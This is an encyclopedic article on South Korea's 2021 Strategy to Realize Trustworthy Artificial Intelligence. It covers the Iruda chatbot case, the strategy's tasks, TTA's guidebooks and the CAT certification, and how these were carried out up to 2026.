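# South Korea's 2021 Strategy to Realize Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence

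## What led to the strategy, 2018 to May 2021

The Strategy to Realize Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence is a South Korean government plan to make AI products safer, fairer and easier to explain, and to win public acceptance of them. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) presented it to a presidential committee on 13 May 2021, with measures running to 2025. Most of the measures were guidance, testing and voluntary certificates for companies, but the plan also included first steps towards binding rules for high-risk AI.

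### A growth plan, an ethics text and a list of laws

South Korea's AI policy initially focused on growth. In October 2019 President Moon Jae-in promised a conference of developers a "negative" system of regulation, which permits whatever the law does not expressly forbid. He summarized it as "approve first, regulate later". That speech opens the English edition of the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the ministries issued jointly in December. The plan contained 100 tasks, including opening public data and developing AI chips, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's summary, *정부 전 부처 합동 ‘인공지능(AI) 국가전략’ 발표* (2019). People-centred AI was the last and shortest of the plan's three parts, with six pages, compared with thirteen on building an AI industry and fourteen on using AI.

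A year later, on 23 December 2020, the Ministry of Science and ICT and a state research institute presented the ethical part as a separate, non-binding document, the Ethics Standards. The ministry's *과기정통부, 사람이 중심이 되는 「인공지능(AI) 윤리기준」 마련* (2020) addressed the standards to everyone from public bodies and companies to ordinary users. The ministry had published a draft on 27 November and held a public hearing on 7 December, so the public had less than four weeks to comment.

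The Ethics Standards derive three principles from their highest value, "humanity". Human dignity means that AI must not harm people's life or health. The public good of society means that vulnerable groups must have access to AI and that it should raise general welfare. Fitness for purpose means that AI is a tool for human life and that people must develop it by ethical means. The standards set ten requirements under these principles: human rights, privacy, diversity, avoidance of harm, public benefit, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency.

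Some of the ten requirements are almost instructions. Han explains in *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions* that safety requires that users can control a system when it makes an error. Solidarity gives engineers much less guidance. The ministry seems to have recognized this difference, because it promised checklists and ethics courses on the same day.

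The third text, the South Korean government's *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020), followed a day later. It is a roadmap of 30 legal reforms, 18 to promote AI and 12 to prevent harm from it. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 법∙제도∙규제 정비 로드맵 발표* (2020) highlights tasks including a basic law on data, a right to demand explanations of automated decisions and object to them, fairness rules for online platforms, and the question of whether an AI system could have legal personality. The roadmap set tasks for ministries and did not itself change any law. Four of its 30 tasks went into the strategy of May 2021.

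### The Iruda case

On 23 December 2020, the same day as the Ethics Standards, the Seoul startup Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot for small talk, on Facebook Messenger. Iruda, often written Lee Luda in English-language media, had the persona of a 20-year-old female student. More than 750,000 people used it within three weeks.

Scatter Lab had used private conversations to make Iruda sound natural. The company ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, where people submitted their chats from KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messenger, to learn how the other person felt about them. It trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users of these apps. It then built a database of about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written to other people, and the model selected its replies from this database.

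Iruda's replies soon caused offence. Asked about lesbians, the chatbot answered, "I hate them, they are creepy", and it described priority seats for pregnant women as disgusting (Lee, *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*, 2021). Users of online forums, meanwhile, swapped methods for drawing it into sexual conversations. Others noticed names and banks in its messages. Scatter Lab responded that its filters had removed real names but had missed some (Yonhap, *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection*, 2021).

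The chatbot Iruda was in service for twenty days. According to the chronology in Choi and Hong's *Identifying Issue Changes of AI Chatbot ‘Iruda’ Case and Its Implications* (2021), it launched on 23 December 2020 and was halted on 12 January 2021, the day after its suspension was announced. On 15 January Scatter Lab announced that it would scrap both the database and the model. Cha's *The Task Left by the 'Iruda Incident'* incorrectly gives the length of service as two weeks, and the full text of the government's strategy, *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (2021), incorrectly gives it as a little over a month.

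The Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, decided the case on 28 April, two weeks before the ministry presented the strategy. It found eight violations of the privacy law and fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,900. Users of the two apps had consented to terms that mentioned "new service development", but the commission's central finding was that nobody could have foreseen a chatbot from those words, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*.

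The commission also contradicted the company's account of how it handled names, finding that Scatter Lab had trained the model without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. The company had also published 1,431 chat sentences containing 22 first names and 34 locations on the code-sharing site GitHub, and had collected data on about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) broke down the number of children by service. In a civil suit, a Seoul district court awarded users up to 400,000 won each in June 2025, and MLex's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* reported the company's appeal.

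All eight violations were about data. The commission did not penalise anything Iruda had written about lesbians or disabled people, which had angered the public most. The decision also unsettled companies. Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), dated the same day as the strategy, warned of considerable regulatory risk for any firm that trains AI on text, voice or images.

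Iruda probably explains the urgency of the strategy better than its content. The minister, Choi Ki-young, linked the strategy to Iruda when he presented it, and the case had made AI ethics a public matter. Choi and Hong found six news articles on Iruda from before 8 January and 340 from the next five days, and by late January the coverage had moved on to lawsuits, rules for developers and ethics education. But the ministry had promised its checklists and courses in December, before anyone had complained about the chatbot, and the legal reforms were already on the roadmap.

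The ministry's first public response, a seminar on AI ethics announced at the end of January, was consistent with this. Koo reports in *Seeking Human-Centered AI* that the stated aim was a balanced policy under which ethical issues would not hold back a young industry.

### What the government meant by trustworthiness

The South Korean government defined trustworthiness as a set of value criteria for dealing with the risks and technical limits of AI and preventing harmful side effects as its use spreads. It named five main attributes. The definitions below are the government's, and the examples come from various parts of the strategy.

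| Attribute | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | What the system does on the basis of its judgements harms neither people nor the environment | A failure: in June 2020 a Tesla in self-driving mode hit an overturned truck on a motorway in Taiwan |
| Explainability | People can understand the grounds for a result, or can analyse afterwards how it came about | A diagnostic system displays the grounds for its diagnosis as an image |
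| Transparency | Users can know and inspect how the system works and what it consists of | A developer records where the training data came from, so that others can audit it |
| Robustness | The system keeps its intended performance under outside interference or extreme conditions | A failure: a classifier rates a photo as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then, after someone adds slight noise, as a gibbon with 99.3% |
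| Fairness | The system reaches no conclusions that discriminate against a particular group | A failure: Amazon's recruitment tool recommended mostly men for technical jobs, and Amazon dropped it |

The government intended trustworthiness to be the means of carrying out the Ethics Standards. An ethics text addresses people and their intentions, but the government argued that machine learning creates problems that good intentions do not prevent. A system that learns from data takes over the bias in the data and reaches its results in ways that are hard to follow. Amazon's recruitment tool, for example, could become sexist without anyone at the company wanting it to. The government therefore looked for properties of the system itself that a developer can build in and somebody else can check. The Ethics Standards demand "safety" of everyone. As an attribute of trustworthiness, safety becomes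 a series of narrower questions, such as whether the developer has fixed in advance how the system will behave when its model misjudges a situation.

The five attributes omit parts of the Ethics Standards. Safety and transparency appear in both lists, and fairness covers much of what the Standards say about diversity, but solidarity, public benefit and privacy have no counterpart among the five. The government put privacy in a note under its list, as one of several further elements still under discussion, although privacy was the one ground on which a regulator had just penalised Scatter Lab. The government may have considered the subject settled, since privacy already had its own law and regulator.

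The government also wanted trustworthiness to make the public more willing to accept AI. Improving AI systems would not necessarily achieve this, because people's trust in a system does not always match its quality.

### The foreign models

The government compared its position with policies that other countries had adopted since about 2018, giving the most space to the European Union's. An expert group of the European Commission had published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019. A list that companies could use to assess themselves under the guidelines' seven headings followed in July 2020. The Korean government counted 146 items in it, including whether a system has a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting a task. *유럽의 인공지능 윤리정책 현황과 시사점* (2021), from the Korean software policy institute SPRI, called the list the real advance over earlier documents, which had mostly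 just declared principles. It recommended that South Korea, after Iruda, take the same step with the checklist the ministry was already planning.

The other European model was the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, only weeks before South Korea's strategy. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) and prohibits those in the first. Most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems, which fall into eight areas and include those used to mark exams, screen job applicants and rate credit. Providers of these systems would have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, ensure human oversight and pass an assessment before selling them.

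The United States took the opposite approach. Federal guidance of January 2020 listed ten principles for trustworthy AI but directed agencies to avoid excessive regulation. The Korean government summarized the American approach as regulating according to risk and after the fact. Google and Microsoft wrote their own principles, and IBM released a free toolkit for detecting bias. Britain, France and Japan had concentrated on ethical codes and guidance.

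South Korea borrowed from both Europe and the United States. The word "trustworthy", the self-assessment and the idea of a high-risk category came from Europe. The American influence shows in the South Korean government's condition that its legal reforms not impair the autonomy of the private sector.

### The ministry's diagnosis

The government found South Korea weak in three areas, including technology and law. It was spending 29.5 billion won on research into explainable, fair and robust AI, and estimated that a single programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, was worth 183 billion won. Companies did not know which rules applied to new services or who would be responsible for an AI system's decisions. In a 2020 survey of AI companies, legal responsibility was the most common concern, at 23.1 per cent, just ahead of wrong decisions, at 21.6 per cent.

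One of the two figures the government relied on for ethics was a ranking by the British consultancy Oxford Insights. It placed South Korea seventh in the world for its government's readiness to use AI but only 21st of 34 countries for responsible use, behind Japan and Singapore. South Korea was not the only country with such a gap. The United States ranked first overall and 24th on responsible use, according to Global Government Forum's *USA tops AI readiness index* (2020). The index was measuring responsible use for the first time, so there were no earlier results for comparison.

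The other figure came from a December 2020 survey by the Future Management Youth Network, a Seoul youth group, in which 55 of 456 citizens (12 per cent) said they would leave an important personal decision to AI. The government also used the survey to argue that the public wanted regulation and did not think it would hamper technology.

This is weak evidence for a claim about national opinion. A random sample of 456 would put the true share within about three points of 12 per cent, but the government did not report how the network had found its respondents, and without random selection that margin means little. The question was also demanding, since somebody who relies on AI for translation or navigation every day could easily answer no. The survey dates from the month before the outcry over Iruda, so the chatbot scandal could not have caused any distrust it recorded.

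## What the strategy of May 2021 set out to do

Several ministries jointly issued the strategy at the 22nd plenary of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution. It was a work plan and imposed no duties by itself. For any duty it called for, a ministry still had to write a rule or parliament had to pass a law. Its vision, in Cha's translation, was "AI that anyone can trust, AI that everyone can enjoy".

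The plan had ten tasks in three strands. English summaries such as CIO Tech Asia's *South Korea’s MSIT releases plan to regulate AI* call the strands "technology, system, ethics", but the Korean word translated as "system" (제도) refers to laws and institutions.

| Strand | Task | Planned steps, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Guidebook, verification and certification | Define requirements, run trials, extend field by field |
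| Technology | Help for companies | Build a testing platform, pilot it, then offer tests and advice |
| Technology | Research | Plan new projects, develop the technology, apply it |
| Law and institutions | Training data | Write production standards, then spread them |
| Law and institutions | High-risk AI | Study foreign rules, draft and consult, bring rules into force |
| Law and institutions | Impact assessment | Develop indicators, try them on public services, extend to private ones |
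| Law and institutions | Legal reform | Write guidelines and technical standards, revise the rules on platforms |
| Ethics | Education | Write a general framework, then courses for each group |
| Ethics | Checklists | Draft and consult, test in practice, consider incentives |
| Ethics | Public debate | Set up an expert forum and an online platform |

The Ministry of Science and ICT remained in overall charge and gave most of the work to public institutes. TTA and an industry group, the Intelligent Information Industry Association, were responsible for the verification framework and the private certificate. The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI) took on checklists and ethics education. The National Information Society Agency was to define the high-risk category and support the legal reforms. Two other institutes managed research projects and surveyed the industry.

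TTA's tests were supposed to be stricter for more dangerous products, but a different agency would decide what counted as high-risk, and would do so on a slower schedule.

### From guidebook to certificate

The first strand covered products from design to launch. A company would consult a guidebook while developing its system, have the finished system verified against the guidebook's requirements, and then apply for a certificate.

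The South Korean government used safety as an example of how TTA might write the guidebook. TTA would start with general principles, in this case the five that the OECD adopted in 2019, and derive the attribute "safety" from the one on security and safety. It would then break the attribute into technical requirements. A developer would have to define which learned results are safe, for instance by limiting the data the system learns from, and build in a fallback for wrong judgements. The guidebook was also to draw on the Ethics Standards, the privacy regulator's checklist and European law, so that developers would find ethical, legal and technical demands in one place. Versions for particular fields, such as medicine and manufacturing, would come later.

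Verification would let the company or an outsider check each requirement. The government gave two examples. In a randomized test, the tester feeds the system arbitrary combinations of data to find out whether its training data were general enough. In a corner-case test, the tester runs scenarios that rarely occur but could end badly, and checks whether the result is dangerous. Both methods examine how a system behaves, which is an improvement on asking a company whether it agrees with a principle.

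A product that passed would qualify for the certificate. The government wanted industry associations to run the certification, at least at first, and companies to take part voluntarily. It reasoned that the market was young, products differed widely, and companies had begun to regulate themselves. The messenger company Kakao had published an algorithm charter in 2018, and the search company Naver had published a set of AI principles in February 2021. Samsung Electronics and the games company NCSoft had started work on theirs.

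The first two reasons are reasonable. A compulsory test that suits a medical scanner would probably suit a voice assistant badly, and in 2021 nobody had much experience of testing either for fairness. The third is weaker, because a charter is a promise and two of the four companies had not finished writing one. All four were also large, while the government itself argued that small firms lacked the staff and money to write and keep such principles. The government cited Scatter Lab, which had raised 5 billion won from SoftBank and still got into trouble.

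Manufacturers and service companies would also sit on the council that set the detailed conditions for the certificate. This would bring in people who knew the products but give companies a say in the standard they would later have to meet.

The government said it would consider a state certificate for AI in fields where it could seriously affect life and health, such as medicine and transport. It wanted to look first at foreign policy, the maturity of Korean industry and its own plans for regulating risky AI. The main foreign example was the EU's proposed AI Act, under which high-risk systems that passed their assessment would carry the CE mark, the European label for products that meet EU rules. The timetable listed the state certificate as something to "consider", but it also scheduled planning, a pilot and wider use by 2025.

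### What one safety check would have caught

To illustrate how the requirements would vary with risk, the government classed a chatbot as low-risk and a self-driving car as high-risk, and listed five possible safety checks.

| Safety check | Chatbot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant sources of input data | Not required | Required |
| A mechanism for comparing inputs | Not required | Required |
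| Exclusion of abnormal data from training | Required | Required |
| Real-time comparison with normal scenarios | Not required | Required |
| Real-time learning and avoidance of danger in unforeseen scenarios | Not required | Required |

Some of the difference reflects how the two products work. A car needs a second sensor in case the first fails, while a chatbot that reads typed messages has nothing comparable to duplicate. But the strategy came four months after Iruda had insulted lesbians and disabled people, which raises the question of what the one remaining check would have done about those insults.

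The check for "abnormal" data would probably not have done much to stop Scatter Lab's chatbot Iruda from making hostile remarks about minorities. Its effect depends on what counts as abnormal, which the example leaves open. If the term means corrupted or statistically unusual records, a hostile remark passes easily, because it is a well-formed sentence of a kind that people do write in private chats. If the developer counts abuse as abnormal, a filter could remove many such remarks before training, but Scatter Lab would also have had to clean Iruda's separate database of replies. No check on training data deals with users who deliberately steer a conversation. The last two checks come closest to monitoring a system in use, but the government required them only of the car.

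These examples, however, were for a single attribute. Hate speech fits better under fairness, and the government sketched a fairness test for smart speakers. An assessor would look for bias in the training data, then examine the transparency and security of the processing, and finally judge whether the output was fair. A similar test of output could have caught Iruda's remarks. The government also named chatbots and smart speakers as the first products for trial certification because it expected ethical problems with them. "Low-risk" in the example therefore seems to have meant that a chatbot was unlikely to injure anyone physically.

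### Incentives, a testing platform and research money

Certification would be voluntary, so the government looked for ways to make it worth having. It proposed to study priority purchasing of certified products by public bodies, contracts without competitive bidding, and taking certification into account in the conditions for joining public projects. Certified companies would also get help with exports and trade fairs. Including certification in the conditions for public projects could have made it mandatory in practice for companies that sold only to the state.

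Alongside the certificate, companies would voluntarily publish information online about their investment in trustworthiness, their certificates, their specialist staff and the training those staff had completed. Buyers could see from this how much effort a company makes, but not its test results or record of failures, which they might reasonably want more.

The government planned to help smaller companies build trustworthy AI. It already ran AI Hub, a website that offered training data and computing power and was accessed 294,000 times between 2018 and 2020. The government would add online tests to measure a system against each attribute of trustworthiness and try it under realistic conditions, so that a start-up could collect data, train a model and verify it in one place. Consultants would advise on risks during design, and the ministry would consider vouchers to pay for such help.

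The research programme was to run from 2022 to 2026, a year longer than the strategy. It had 45 billion won for explainability and 20 billion for fairness, while the project on robustness was still being planned and had no budget. The total of 65 billion won was more than twice the value of existing projects on all three subjects.

The new explainability project aimed to develop software that engineers could attach to a finished AI system. Earlier Korean research had built explanation into models from the start, which doesn't help with the many systems designed without it. The government's example was an automated insurance adjuster that divides the blame for a car accident and writes a report giving its reasons. The more ambitious fairness project called for software that would read rules such as the Ethics Standards, automatically identify where bias might arise, and correct the system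 by retraining it on part of the data or changing part of the algorithm. A recruitment system could then adapt each year as the employer's criteria changed. Researchers working on robustness would study attacks that mislead a robot by combining several kinds of input, such as sound, video and location.

TTA would have to write requirements on explainability and fairness in 2021, years before these projects could deliver the tools for meeting them.

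### Data, high-risk AI and the rights of users

The second strand began with training data. The government wanted one production standard for public and private datasets, with measures for both the production process and the finished data. An assessor would ask, for example, whether the producer had checked copyright and privacy law in advance, whether the data were varied enough, whether the labels were accurate, and whether a model trained on the data reached the expected performance. The standard would apply first to the Data Dam, a public programme that had built 191 datasets by May 2021 and aimed for 1,300 by 2025. Users could report errors, and the organisation that built the dataset would have to correct them for a year.

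The government planned to create a category for high-risk AI and require companies to tell users that a service used such AI before providing it. It defined the category only as AI that could pose a risk to people. It reproduced the eight areas in the EU's proposal for comparison and left its own list to later research and consultation.

The South Korean government committed itself only to notifying users. It put the rights to refuse the service, request an explanation of its results and file objections under medium- and long-term review, and wanted to consider foreign legislation, the effect on industry, public acceptance and technical feasibility first. Press reports made the plan sound firmer. Cha wrote that users, once notified, would be able to do all three, for example when AI screened their job applications.

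With notice alone, a job applicant learns that software will judge the application but cannot demand a human reader or find out why the software rejected it. Notice is easy to confuse with the three rights because a diagram in the strategy showed them together as steps in using a service. A separate bill to amend the Personal Information Protection Act, which the government had announced in January 2021, also contained these rights, but only for fully automated decisions that were based on personal data and had legal or other significant effects on someone. The strategy left open whether the duty of notice would come through that act, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (the country's general law on digital policy) or a new law.

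The ministry proposed to use two existing powers in the Framework Act. One, in Article 56, allows the state to assess the social impact of influential digital services. Assessors would examine qualities such as a service's safety and transparency. The plan suggested grading a service's negative effects from minimal to large, based on how long they last and whether they can be reversed, and recommending stricter measures for higher grades. Trials would start with public services, such as traffic systems and automated administration. The Korean proposal relied on recommendations, whereas Canada, one of the government's models, required its own agencies to complete an assessment before introducing an automated decision system.

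Article 21 is stronger because it obliges companies whose technology closely affects people's life or physical safety to follow standards that the minister issues. The ministry had issued none because it considered the industry too immature, but it now planned to prepare technical standards for fields such as medicine, with a target of 2022. These standards were one of four reforms that the strategy took from the legal roadmap of December 2020. The others were a guideline to help companies supervise their own algorithms, rules on the fairness and transparency of platform algorithms, and criteria for disclosing how an algorithm works without revealing trade secrets. The platform rules had the earliest deadline, the end of June 2021, about seven weeks after the strategy was released.

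### Ethics courses, checklists and a forum

The third strand was the least controversial and the quickest to start. A general framework would set the aims of AI ethics education, and separate courses for citizens, developers and schoolchildren would follow. In a sample exercise, developers identify everyone a system affects, choose a new goal that reflects those people's values, find suitable training data and redesign the system. Schools would get new material within existing subjects from 2025. Regional education offices and schools could decide whether to create a separate course or textbook.

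The checklists were to turn the Ethics Standards into questions. Researchers and developers would receive theirs in 2021, and providers and users in 2022. One sample question is whether the developer has considered how people differ in their preferences and ability to use a system. Developers could spend weeks on that question or tick it without thought, which is the usual weakness of self-assessment. The government suggested making the checklists part of the certification criteria, which might have helped because someone else would then look at the answers.

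For public debate, the government planned an expert forum and a website where anyone could comment. Its model was the European AI Alliance, the European Commission's online forum, which had more than 4,000 participants. The debate was to start with the developers' checklist.

At a public seminar in Seoul in November 2021, the organisers presented drafts of the checklist, the guidebook and the education framework, according to Asia Economy's *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*. The World Bank's *Harnessing trustworthy artificial intelligence* adds that a survey of public opinion followed over the next two months. The ethics text behind the checklists changed when the Ministry of Science and ICT announced new national AI ethics principles on 24 August 2026. Ten days earlier, 최 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질* that the ministry also planned new checklists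 for companies and new teaching materials.

### The ranking targets

The government aimed for South Korea to rank fifth in the world in responsible use of AI, tenth as a trustworthy society and third in cyber safety by 2025. Cha reported these targets without naming an index for any of them, and it is hard to tell whether the country met them.

The goal for responsible use very probably refers to the Oxford Insights ranking that the government had cited as evidence of weakness. South Korea would have had to rise from 21st place to fifth in five years. The index was an odd measure for this strategy, which put most of its effort into products made by companies. According to *인간과 인공지능(AI)의 공존을 위한 사회·윤리적 쟁점* (2021), from the state research institute KISTI, the index rated how responsibly governments use AI, under the headings of inclusivity, accountability, transparency and privacy. Certifying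 a private chatbot would do little for such a score. It is unclear whether Oxford Insights still published this ranking in 2025, or where South Korea would then have stood. The goal of a trustworthy society is even vaguer, and could refer to any of several measures of social trust.

At least two rankings could be used to measure cyber safety, and their results differ. The National Cyber Security Index's *Korea (Republic of)* (2025) ranked the country 33rd in April 2025, thirty places short of the goal of third. The same profile lists South Korea as "T1" in another ranking, the Global Cybersecurity Index. Many countries share that tier, so it doesn't show whether South Korea came third.

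## How guidebooks and certification put the strategy into practice, 2021 to 2026

TTA had a draft of the guidebook within about six months. Cha Soonil, a TTA director, presented it at the ministry's public seminar on 23 November 2021. Three professors, two chief executives and a researcher from KISDI discussed it, according to Asia Economy. A consumer organisation also took part, but on the panel about the ethics checklist.

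### From a draft to a standard

The first edition, the ministry and TTA's *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* (2022), argued that existing AI principles were too abstract for engineers to apply, and that small firms lacked the staff to devise their own requirements and tests. It offered 14 requirements and 59 items to check. (The introduction to the Korean draft incorrectly gives 16 requirements.) Developers could tick yes, no or not applicable, and could use only the parts that suited their product.

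To choose the requirements, TTA's researchers compared lists of attributes from the European Commission, the OECD and standards bodies. They then kept four of the ten requirements in the Ethics Standards that they thought engineers could address technically: diversity, accountability, safety and transparency. They left out privacy. They also redefined transparency. In the strategy, it had meant that users could know and inspect how a system works. The guidebook defined it as the degree to which the grounds and workings of the other attributes conform to "universal rationality", which is much harder to check.

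TTA issued three editions of its guidebook for particular fields in 2022 and three more in 2023, and began to offer companies consulting on trustworthiness. The 2023 general edition has 15 requirements and 67 items. TTA added requirements on governance and test planning, and dropped a separate requirement that developers report the confidence level of a model's output and decide what happens when it is low.

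By then ChatGPT had shifted attention to generative AI. In May 2023 a vice minister met TTA, KISDI, Naver and LG to review progress in response to its spread, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Meeting to Ensure AI Ethics*. On 25 October the ministry presented a follow-up plan on AI ethics and trustworthiness. Voluntary certification would start in November, with a pilot by December for companies developing high-risk AI. The government had originally wanted to start with chatbots and smart speakers. The ministry also promised guidelines for generative AI, recommended watermarks on AI-generated content and was considering making labels on such content mandatory, according to Daum News' *Gov't to enhance AI trustworthiness with watermarking* (2023).

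The minister defended this work in The Korea Times (2023) as help for exporters rather than a burdensome regulation, arguing that products without assurances of safety could not compete at home or abroad. The 2023 plan is easy to confuse with the 2021 strategy because the OECD's policy register lists the plan under the strategy's English name, *Strategy to Realize Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

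On 6 December 2023 the ministry and TTA turned the 15 requirements into a standard, TTAK.KO-10.1497. It is an industry association's standard, which ranks below a national one. Its use is voluntary, but anyone who adopts it must meet all 15 requirements. Shin & Kim's *국내 최초 인공지능 신뢰성 단체표준 제정* (2023) explains that TTA made them all mandatory with high-risk AI in mind, as defined in a bill then before parliament.

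That departed from both earlier texts. The 2022 guidebook let developers choose, and the strategy's example had exempted a chatbot from four of five safety checks. TTA said it would standardize the verification process and write risk-based items for each field. It is unclear how much of this work TTA has completed, or whether a newer general guidebook has replaced the 2023 edition.

### An AI job interview under the 2023 guidebook

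The 15 requirements roughly follow a product's life cycle. TTA divided each requirement into narrower questions, then divided those questions into the items that a developer or assessor checks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) published the full list in a comparison that TTA wrote.

| Stage | Requirements | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Risk management; governance; a test plan | 11 |
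| Data | Information about the data; abnormal data; bias in training data | 19 |
| Model | Open-source software; bias in the model; defence against attacks; explanation of results | 12 |
| System | Bias in the code and interface; a safe mode and alerts; explanations that users understand | 14 |
| Operation | Records of decisions and changes; information about the service and its limits | 11 |

Muhayu, a Korean company, has a CAT certificate for Monster, an AI job-interview service. Monster asks applicants questions, generates follow-up questions from their answers, and assesses their answers, attitude and communication skills. It then gives the employer an assessment of how well each applicant fits the job and the organisation, according to Venture Square's *Muhayu 'Monster' acquires AI reliability check and certification 1.0*.

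The table below applies some of the items to a service of this kind. The evidence illustrates what a developer could show and does not describe TTA's audit of Muhayu. "Protected attributes" are characteristics such as sex, age or disability that could lead to discrimination if the model learned from them.

| Item | Evidence a developer could show |
|---|---|
| Has the developer identified the risks and their wider effects? (01-1a) | A list of risks with their causes and severity, such as low scores for applicants who stammer |
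| Has it developed measures against them and confirmed that the effects shrank? (01-2a) | Scores for the same recorded interviews before and after a correction |
| Has it analysed the protected attributes and explained why it selected them? (04-1c, 06-2a) | A data sheet listing the attributes, the reasons, and whether the model uses them |
| Has it reduced the impact of features that may create bias? (06-2b) | A test of whether scores change when engineers alter only the pitch of a voice |
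| Has it chosen a suitable technique for removing bias, and figures for monitoring it? (08-1a, 08-1b) | Reasons for the technique, and monthly pass rates for men and women |
| Has it reviewed whether results need an explanation, and given users one? (10-3a, 10-3b) | A sample report linking each score to passages in the interview |
| Has it considered human intervention where a decision has large effects and is very uncertain? (12-1c) | A rule that sends uncertain cases to a recruiter, and a log of how often recruiters overrule the software |

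A developer who works through this list seriously will learn a lot. For instance, deleting the applicant's sex from the data doesn't help much if the model can infer it from the voice, and the item on features that create bias should prompt somebody to check for this. The item on wider effects matters too, because about 700 companies use Monster or Muhayu's software for assessing written applications, and one fault could lead several of them to reject the same applicant.

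But developers can meet some items without solving the problem. Suppose that 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women pass the interview, so that the women's pass rate is three quarters of the men's. A developer that tracks this ratio every month can truthfully say that it has chosen an indicator and is managing it, because TTA set no minimum ratio.

The item on explanation has a different gap, because it concerns "users", and the user of an interview service could be the recruiter. A developer could then answer yes to the item after explaining every score to the employer and nothing to the rejected applicant, even though TTA's standard lists people affected by AI separately from customers.

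### What the American comparison left unmatched

In December 2024 TTA, in consultation with NIST, compared the guidebook's 67 items with the 72 subcategories of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide. Four of the items have no equivalent in the framework, and 19 of the subcategories have none in the guidebook.

The four Korean items are narrow engineering checks: plotting the distribution of the training data, collecting data with different devices, checking that engineers have not removed too many features, and looking for bias in the user interface. The 19 American subcategories are mostly about organisational decisions. Two concern risk tolerance, meaning how much risk the organisation will accept, and another concerns whether to go ahead with a system at all. A company following the guidebook would therefore write down its risks and its measures against them,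 but no item would require it to state in advance what would stop a launch.

The 67 items also don't cover how to decommission a system, although in the 2022 guidebook TTA listed deciding to scrap a system after a fatal problem as one of its operators' tasks. Scatter Lab's withdrawal of Iruda had recently shown Korean companies why they needed such guidance. Other omissions include documenting the risks that remain after all measures are taken, checking whether the tests are effective, and monitoring pre-trained models. Monitoring these models has become more important as companies build products on language models that others trained.

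The number of matches somewhat overstates how closely the guidebook corresponds to NIST's framework. NIST calls for regular safety evaluations and a demonstration that the system is safe and can fail safely. TTA matched this with an item on whether the developer has obtained a simulator, if it needs one. It also matched NIST's subcategory on privacy risk with the two items on protected attributes, which concern discrimination.

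None of the 67 items covers whether people agreed to the use of their data. Scatter Lab could have documented the source of Iruda's training data perfectly and still have broken the privacy law. TTA's researchers consulted the privacy regulator's checklist for the 2022 edition and removed duplicate material from their sources. Developers still need that checklist, although the guidebook was also supposed to cover legal requirements.

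### The CAT certificate

Under CAT, outside assessors from TTA examine a company's risk management and how it governs the technology, as well as attributes such as explainability, fairness and security. Venture Square says there are six attributes but names nine, so the exact criteria of version 1.0 are uncertain. Version 2.0 was in use by July 2026, when the telecoms company KT obtained certification under it for a language model with 32 billion parameters. *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’* (Yun, 2026) describes CAT as private and self-regulatory.

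The certificate is only partly private, because the ministry funds TTA's work on trustworthiness. The government had wanted industry associations to run the certificate, but TTA runs it. One team at TTA's Center for Trustworthy AI operates CAT, advises businesses and develops verification tools. So the organisation that wrote the guidebook also helps companies follow it and decides which of them pass. This probably makes the process easier for small firms, but it gives TTA a reason not to fail its own clients.

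In May 2026 TTA awarded Gyeonggi Province the first CAT certificate for governance. The certificate covers how the provincial government decides on and supervises its use of AI, rather than any particular AI system, and the governor is ultimately responsible. DigitalToday reported that TTA assessed decision-making, data use, organisational culture and values, compliance and risk management against ISO/IEC 38507:2022, an international standard on how organisations govern AI.

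TTA has awarded CAT certificates to Monster, two KT models and Gyeonggi's governance system, but the total number is unclear. It is also unclear how many applicants fail, how long a certificate lasts and whether assessors run the product themselves. These details matter for judging a certificate. France's national testing laboratory, for example, repeats its audit of certified AI developers every year for three years.

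TTA also awards "AX" (AI transformation) certificates, which are separate from CAT. The software company Hancom received one for usability in February 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Hancom's AI assistant earns TTA's AX certification*. In August TTA launched another for manufacturing, which covers the process from collecting factory data to operating the finished system. TTA took the criteria from international standards on data quality, AI testing and manufacturing systems. 홍 (2026), in *TTA, 제조 특화 AX 인증 서비스 시행*, traces the manufacturing certificate to a project of the ministry for small businesses, so it is not simply a manufacturing version of the strategy's certificate.

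### What the answers can establish

Many of the 67 items have the form "Have you prepared measures?" One covers defences against poisoning attacks, which insert manipulated data into a system's training, and evasion attacks, which subtly alter its input. A developer who answers yes and provides documents has shown that defences exist, but testing whether they work requires attacking the system and counting how often the attacks succeed.

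The strategy had envisaged tests of this kind. The guidebook includes a requirement to plan tests, and some items call for confirmation that a measure worked, but no item, as worded, sets a minimum result.

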